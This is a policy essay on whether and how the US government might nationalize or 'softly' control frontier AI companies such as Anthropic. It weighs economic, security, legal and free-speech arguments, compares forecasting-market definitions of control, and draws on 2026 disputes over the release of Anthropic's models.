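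Some advocates of public ownership argue that public owners could publish the models, refuse advertising, train only on licensed data and stop duplicating each other's large training runs. They also think democratic oversight would keep the models responsive to the public instead of to shareholders.

Their economic argument has a weakness. If the models are close to interchangeable and good ones are free, the public would lose little when one developer failed, so there would be little reason to buy it. Schneier and Sanders can answer that the valuable part is a team of talented researchers that would be hard to reassemble, and that a company can do a lot of good without being able to charge for it. This is a reasonable argument for public research funding, but it supports buying these companies only if their teams would stay together under the new owner.

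Others argue for government control on national security grounds. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series Situational Awareness (2024) that no start-up can protect its most important secrets from foreign intelligence services, and that superintelligence belongs under a government's chain of command. But the government's record on secrets is mixed. The Manhattan Project was one of the most closely guarded programmes in American history, yet Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, gave the Soviet Union the design of the atomic bomb. Congress could also require stronger security at AI companies without the government running them, as it does for nuclear power plants.

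The stronger part of Aschenbrenner's argument is about legitimacy. Voters did not choose Anthropic's founders and can't remove them. If a model becomes powerful enough to affect the balance of power between countries, it is hard to justify letting seven people and a trust decide whether to release it. Regulation may be enough if officials only need to stop dangerous releases. It would be much less satisfactory if the important choices were about what to build next, because a regulator can influence those choices but not make them.

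### The case against

R Street, the think tank where Adam Thierer works, opposes both outright government ownership and partial stakes. It argues that officials would have to pick which companies and technical ideas to support, and companies would compete for political favour rather than for customers. Its example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American airline routes and fares. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to run the board, concluded that it protected the airlines so thoroughly that the best solution was to abolish it.

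Supporters of public ownership can argue that the Civil Aeronautics Board's history is at least as much a warning about oversight, since the board regulated private airlines but did not own them. They can add that a public laboratory has no shareholders who profit from captured officials. R Street also cites OECD reports of patronage and political interference in state-owned companies. That evidence is more relevant to nationalization, and Schneier and Sanders propose more rigorous oversight by Congress but say little else about how their agency would avoid the same problems.

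R Street's other main concern is freedom of expression. People increasingly use AI to find information and write, so whoever sets a model's rules influences what they read. If the government ran the leading models, officials could shape answers about themselves. One reply is that citizens could sue a public laboratory for discriminating against their views under the First Amendment, which doesn't restrain private companies such as OpenAI. But courts generally let the government choose its own message, and a judge might treat a public model's answers as the government's own speech. Outside auditors would also find it hard to prove that training had tilted a model slightly towards the party in power.

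Nationalization would also remove a developer's ability to refuse government demands. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic could refuse to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance because it was a separate company with its own leaders, lawyers and income. If the government had owned Anthropic, an official could have removed the restriction with a memorandum. People who trust elected officials more than founders will see that control as an argument for nationalization, but elections are a slow remedy for secret surveillance, and a supplier that can refuse gives the public another chance to find out about it.

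Private ownership does not guarantee diversity, because the few companies that train the best models can agree with one another or yield to the same official. Nationalizing one company while its rivals stayed private would harm competition much less than nationalizing them all, but it would create the same conflict of interest as a government shareholding.

### Would the researchers stay?

Officials can seize an AI developer's shares, chips and weights, but they cannot force its employees to keep working. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude, and California law generally lets employees leave for a competitor. The Cairo Review raises the concern that nationalized Chinese developers could lose their best researchers, and this risk is greater in the United States, where leaving is easier.

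Employees can undermine a board's decision by threatening to leave together. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and he returned within five days. Together, the staff's threat and Microsoft's offer kept the board from enforcing its decision. A government-appointed board might face the same threat in its first week.

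Schneier and Sanders accept that some employees would leave after a takeover. They want pay in line with the civil service, where the main salary scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, and would let dissatisfied employees look elsewhere. The most sought-after AI researchers earn millions. Whether these researchers left would depend on their alternatives, as Schneier and Sanders point out, and private companies might not offer much after the market collapse they have in mind. A takeover during a boom, or of one developer while its rivals were hiring, would probably drive away the employees who matter most.

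Thousands of scientists joined the Manhattan Project for modest salaries because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and some AI researchers would likewise work for the government if they thought the danger was comparable. Others would refuse on principle to build military systems. Many of the field's best researchers are foreign citizens, who would struggle to get security clearances even if they wanted to stay.

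America's national laboratories offer one way around the salary limit. The government owns Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design nuclear weapons, but contractors manage them and employ most of the staff, so civil service pay scales do not apply to those employees. An AI laboratory organized this way might keep many more of its researchers, but the government would own the laboratory while a private contractor handled hiring, experiments and much of the daily management.

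## Whether partial powers can add up to control

Soft nationalization is the thesis that a state can use many partial powers to gain effective control of private AI companies without owning them. The researchers Cheng and Katzke set it out in 2024 as an alternative to Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction of a single government project like the Manhattan Project. They expected American officials to combine inspections, licences, contracts, special shares and board seats, and to add more powers as AI became more dangerous.

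### The argument

Cheng and Katzke listed thirteen sets of "policy levers", many of which run from mild to intrusive. Influence over management, for example, could begin with government advisers and end with officials appointing the executives. Limits on development could begin with reports on large training runs and end with a ban. Their argument has three premises:

1. The government wants only certain kinds of control over AI, mainly those that affect national security.
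2. Partial powers can supply them with far less expense and legal trouble than taking over companies, some of which were worth more than $1 trillion.
3. Officials will use these powers in growing combinations as their security fears grow.

Cheng and Katzke concluded that the line between regulation and nationalization would blur, and that officials would take over a company only as a last resort. They did not consider every lever nationalization, and agreed with a critic that the term doesn't fit monitoring and oversight well.

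### What the government wants

In 2026, American officials mostly fought with AI companies over military uses, hacking abilities and foreign access. They did not try to set the price of Claude or choose its consumer features. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes a national security directive of 5 June that also concerned the government's own use of AI. It told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit that use.

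But officials also want money, as the talks about public stakes showed. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) distinguishes ownership mechanisms that redistribute AI's economic gains from those that strengthen public oversight. A government that wants the gains has a reason to own shares even if it already has all the control it needs.

The premise also depends on how powerful AI becomes. If models did most of the world's research, a developer's choices about training, chips and hiring would all affect national security. A government that believed this would probably overcome the legal and financial obstacles to a takeover. In Cheng and Katzke's most extreme scenario, a biotech start-up's AI can design viruses that target particular ethnic groups, and the government responds by buying the whole company.

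### Vetoes, payments and threats

The most obvious objection to the second premise is that no number of vetoes can make a company build something. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer can release one of four versions of a model, each with different safeguards, or release none.

| Version | Value to the company |
| --- | --- |
| A | $400 million |
| B | $300 million |
| C | $100 million |
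| D | −$50 million |
| No release | $0 |

Officials who can veto any version can get B by blocking A, or C by blocking A and B. They cannot get D, because the company would rather release nothing. Officials can therefore use vetoes to steer a company to any option it prefers to doing nothing, but not to an option it likes less.

The US government has other powers that could get the company to make D, though the objection is right about vetoes alone. A government contract that paid $60 million for D would turn the company's loss into a $10 million profit. A threat to exclude the company from $80 million of other business would also work, because refusing would then cost more than making D. Officials might even order D under the Defense Production Act, if the courts let them. They would still depend on the company's staff to know how to make D, or even to think of it.

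A few powers can be enough if the government wants to control a model rather than the whole company. Anderson-Samways and Delaney give two hypothetical examples in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, a forecasting study for the think tank IAPS. In one, the White House gets daily reports on a training run and can halt it, but never does. In the other, a law requires companies to give the government a copy of any model with militarily important abilities. Neither arrangement alone meets their definition of a government-led project, but they note that a combination could. A government with both powers could halt the training of a model it feared and use one it wanted without the company's consent, while the company's leaders still ran everything else.

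### Agencies that disagree

The US government often does not act as one. Chatham House notes that while the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court, the company's engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, use Mythos against adversaries.

Disagreement among agencies makes it harder for officials to direct a company, but not to block it. If five agencies can each stop a release, and each independently objects to one release in ten, about 59% of releases (0.9⁵) get past all five, compared with 90% if only one agency had a veto. But if one agency wants a safeguard removed and another wants it strengthened, the company cannot satisfy both, and may be able to enlist one against the other.

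A president can settle many of these conflicts, as the 5 June directive did for contracts, so the objection holds only to the extent that the president lets them continue.

### When a court removes one power

Courts can also take away individual powers. Just Security argues that courts would immediately frustrate a permit system for AI models if no statute plausibly authorized it. Losing one power matters less if officials can replace it with another.

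Suppose officials have three legal powers, each with an independent 50% chance of being upheld in court. If any one of them is enough to block a release, the chance that officials can block it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If they need all three to direct the company, the chance that they can direct it is 0.5³, or 12.5%.

The Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic could partly substitute for each other. After a judge struck down one, the appeals court upheld the other, so the Pentagon could still exclude Anthropic from its contracts. An essay in the Harvard Law Review likewise considers whether sanctions law could have supported the June order if export rules did not. An informal request is even more durable because it gives a court little to strike down.

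Partial powers therefore add up fairly easily to a veto over releases, but they let agencies direct a company only if the agencies agree, the courts allow it and the company has too much to lose by refusing.

### Whether the powers keep growing

The Cairo Review predicts that the American government will expand its role in three stages. The first is visibility, through reports and tests. The second is conditional permission, such as limits on who may use a model. The third is operational integration, with classified development and government priority on computing capacity. This could happen faster if a dangerous new ability emerges, officials discover a training run too late, the military comes to depend on AI, or China makes a breakthrough.

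Events since 2023 are consistent with a general increase in government control, but not a steady one. The Trump administration rescinded President Biden's reporting requirement, cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30 and lifted the controls on Anthropic's models after 18 days. Chatham House calls this approach volatile. Still, the government kept some of the power it had gained. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to cooperate on protocols for future models as well, and the Commerce Department can reimpose restrictions if the company breaks its commitments.

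Escalation also has drawbacks that may slow it. The Cairo Review points out that foreign customers who fear sudden American restrictions have more reason to choose open models, particularly Chinese ones. Chatham House observes that restrictions imposed just before release do not slow the development of more capable models.

The Cairo Review concludes that the key battleground is "no longer ownership but authority". This describes June 2026 well, when officials decided who could use Mythos 5 without owning any shares in Anthropic. It is also right to include cloud providers in the contest, since Amazon, which sells Anthropic computing power, reportedly alerted officials to the weakness in Fable. But the conclusion is too strong as a general claim, because the power to replace a company's board can bring authority over its releases, and the reverse is not true.

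### The same month under four definitions

Whether the government took control in June 2026 depends on the definition of control. Four definitions made for forecasting give different answers.

Manifold's question about Anthropic is whether officials can override the board and executives. Kalshi, an exchange where people bet real money on events, asks whether the government has taken "operational control of any private AI company or project". That wording comes from PredictMarketCap, a site that tracks prediction markets, and does not define operational control.

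The forecaster Nathan Young wrote a checklist for soft nationalization, which appears in Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*. It requires at least one condition from two of these three categories:

- Management: permanent government liaisons with broad oversight authority, two or more government board seats, or federal approval of executives.
- Operations: for example, federal licences for large training runs, mandatory security clearances for some researchers, or government approval of every foreign customer.
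- Finance: a government share with vetoes, more than 25% of the votes, or a profit cap or compulsory profit-sharing.

The last definition comes from a study of who controlled 27.5 important inventions since the 1880s. It counts the government as in control if it can make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment. The study applies this definition to the first artificial general intelligence, so applying it to Anthropic's models uses only the study's threshold.

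| Definition | June facts that fit | Facts that do not fit | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manifold's override test | The order overrode Anthropic's decision to deploy two models | It could also count as regulatory compliance, which the question excludes | Disputable, probably no |
| Kalshi's operational control | The Commerce Department decided which organizations could use Mythos 5 | Anthropic's staff ran the model and the company | Probably no |
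| Young's checklist | Anthropic needed a licence for any foreign customer of the two models | No liaisons, board seats, special shares or profit-sharing | No, one category at most |
| Half of important decisions | Officials decided on release and influenced customers and safeguards | Anthropic decided on training, and on its other models | Depends on which decisions count |

The last verdict depends on which decisions are counted. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government can be credited with the whole decision on release and perhaps half of each of the decisions on customers and safeguards. When it allowed partners to use Mythos again, Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote, "I have determined that appropriate safeguards are in place", according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). The government's share adds up to two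 decisions out of four if training is the only other one, which just reaches the threshold. If spending and the choice of leaders also count, its share is two out of six, which falls short. Its role in these decisions lasted 18 days and covered two models.

Manifold's question sets no minimum length for an override. A strict reader could argue that 18 days were enough, or that the Commerce Department still has the power because it can reimpose the controls. Most people would probably expect a takeover to involve more than that.

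Young's checklist is easy to satisfy. The June licence requirement plus one permanent liaison with broad authority at Anthropic could have changed the answer to "yes". American nuclear power plants, which hardly anyone would call nationalized, would probably qualify too, because they have resident federal inspectors and must follow special federal cybersecurity rules.

### What the forecasts measure

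These were the latest available prices for the forecasting questions. Octagon AI, a site that analyses prediction markets, reports the Kalshi price, and Coinrithm's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* reports the price for Young's question. Another question comes from Metaculus, where people forecast without betting.

| Event | Deadline | Chance | Date of price | Participation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
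| Functional control of Anthropic (Manifold) | End of 2027 | 14% | 19 April 2026 | 4 traders, 150 units of play money |
| Government control of any US AI company or project (Metaculus) | Before 2029 | 23% | 4 June 2026 | Dozens of forecasters |
| Operational control of any AI company or project (Kalshi) | Before 2030 | 40% | 7 June 2026 | 419 contracts |
| Soft nationalization of any frontier developer (Manifold) | Before 2030 | 79% | 19 June 2026 | 12 forecasters |

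The chances range from 14% to 79% largely because the questions cover different events, companies and periods. Only the price for Young's question was recorded after the order against Anthropic, and it had barely changed from 78% a year earlier.

Most of these markets are too thin to rely on. A Kalshi contract pays $1 if the event happens, so 419 contracts could pay out at most $419. Octagon AI found no news to explain why the price fell by nine percentage points on 16 April and rose by nine two days later. The forecast with the broadest support, Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), has been fairly stable. It had 82 forecasters and stood at 20% in November 2025.

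Young's question also has a stricter version, "hard nationalization", which requires majority government ownership or comprehensive control. In June 2025, eight Manifold traders put the chance of that happening to any frontier developer at 47%. Hard nationalization would surely count as operational control, so its chance should be no higher than Kalshi's 40% for the same deadline. The two prices are a year apart, but the higher price for the stricter outcome is another reason not to trust them.

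Anderson-Samways and Delaney questioned a smaller group more carefully, in a three-hour workshop in 2025 with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The participants considered a future AI system that would make leading teams' research on algorithms and new designs ten times faster. They assumed that someone would first develop it in the United States by the end of 2035, and estimated the chance that a government-led project would build and acquire it. A project counted only if the government decided when to start and stop developing the model, acquired the finished model, and decided how to use it.

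The forecasters' average was 28% and the subject experts' was 40%. Across all eleven participants it was 34%, with an average 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%. These are not estimates of the chance that the government will nationalize an AI company. The 34% divides as follows:

| Form of the project | Chance |
| --- | --- |
| The government leads a consortium of laboratories | 14% |
| One private company builds the system under a voluntary contract | 9% |
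| A government laboratory builds it | 4% |
| The government nationalizes a company's project partway through | 4% |
| The government legally compels one company to build it | 3% |

Participants thus gave only 4% to what most people mean by nationalization, about an eighth of the total. The forecasts offer some support for Cheng and Katzke's view that officials would prefer less drastic methods, but less for the idea that regulation alone will give the government control, because strong rules and oversight did not count as a government-led project.

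### Who answers for harm

If officials only set rules for a model, people harmed by it would normally sue its developer. If officials made the decisions that led to the harm, responsibility is much less clear. Under the Superfund law, the government can be liable as an operator if it ran the polluting part of a private factory, but that law covers hazardous waste, not AI.

The general law on suing the federal government makes it harder for victims to recover damages. It bars most claims over officials' policy judgements, and it does not make the government liable for its contractors' negligence. In United States v. Orleans (1976), the Supreme Court held that federal money and detailed federal standards did not make a local organization part of the government. The test was whether federal officials supervised the organization's day-to-day operations.

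A company may also have a defence if it did what officials wanted. In Boyle v. United Technologies (1988), a Marine drowned after a helicopter crash because he could not open the escape hatch. The Court held that a maker of military equipment is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the maker warned officials of any dangers that it knew about but they did not.

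According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. That approval would probably not protect Anthropic in court, since Fable is a commercial product and there is no public evidence that officials wrote its specifications. But if a developer built a model to detailed military instructions, the developer could cite Boyle and the government could say it had made a policy judgement, which might leave an injured person with nobody to sue.

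### Owners and users

Owners have a better claim to compensation when officials take possession of their business than when officials restrict it. A series of partial powers could therefore cost shareholders almost as much as a seizure without entitling them to payment. The Cairo Review predicts that Washington will avoid a direct takeover for as long as possible, partly because it would raise difficult questions about compensation, liability and the Constitution.

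The classification also affects users, who can generally bring constitutional free speech claims only against the government. In Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp. (1995), an artist sued the passenger railway Amtrak for rejecting a political billboard. Congress had declared in Amtrak's founding law that the railway was not part of the government. The Supreme Court held that Amtrak was part of the government for free speech purposes, because Congress had created it by special law to pursue government goals and the government had permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

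An AI company under soft nationalization would meet neither condition. Suppose officials quietly persuaded a developer to make its model refuse questions about a protest movement. If Congress had set up the developer and officials appointed most of its board, users could sue it directly for violating their free speech rights. Users of a private developer would first have to prove that officials had coerced it or that the decision was otherwise effectively theirs, which is difficult when officials apply the pressure by telephone.

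### Power in one executive

Partial powers can also concentrate authority over advanced AI in the presidency. Nationalizing a company normally requires a vote in Congress, and Schneier and Sanders want Congress to carry out and oversee the takeover they propose. By contrast, the June order required only one letter from a cabinet secretary, and the framework for reviewing new models is still secret.

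These powers can also reach more companies than ownership would. Taking over Anthropic would give a president control of one developer, while the power to block any release would give weaker control over all of them and a way to favour those that cooperated. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a regulatory choke point built with good intentions "will inevitably become a tool of political power" for later administrations. Courts, published criteria and fixed deadlines can limit such abuse, so "inevitably" is too strong, but few of those limits applied to the June order.

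Leaving every release decision to the leaders of a few companies would also concentrate power. A law that let officials block dangerous models on stated grounds, with quick court review, would restrain the companies without giving the president unlimited discretion.

### Two opposite mistakes

Calling every rule a takeover can exaggerate the government's control. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a June article in the newsletter Transformer, concluded that a developer now needs the government's permission to release a frontier model. But it also cites an official's admission that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release of its latest models, so Anthropic evidently had not needed permission to release them. If people describe modest duties such as publishing a safety report as nationalization, legislators may reject useful oversight, and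 the public may take less notice when officials start choosing a company's leaders.

Share ownership alone does not show who controls a company. Readers of Manifold's question could miss this because it resolves to "no" if Anthropic "remains a private entity", even though it also counts a power to override the board as control. Jingye kept all its shares in British Steel for 15 months while ministers had the power to run the company's steelworks. An AI company's shares could likewise keep trading while an official decided which models it released.
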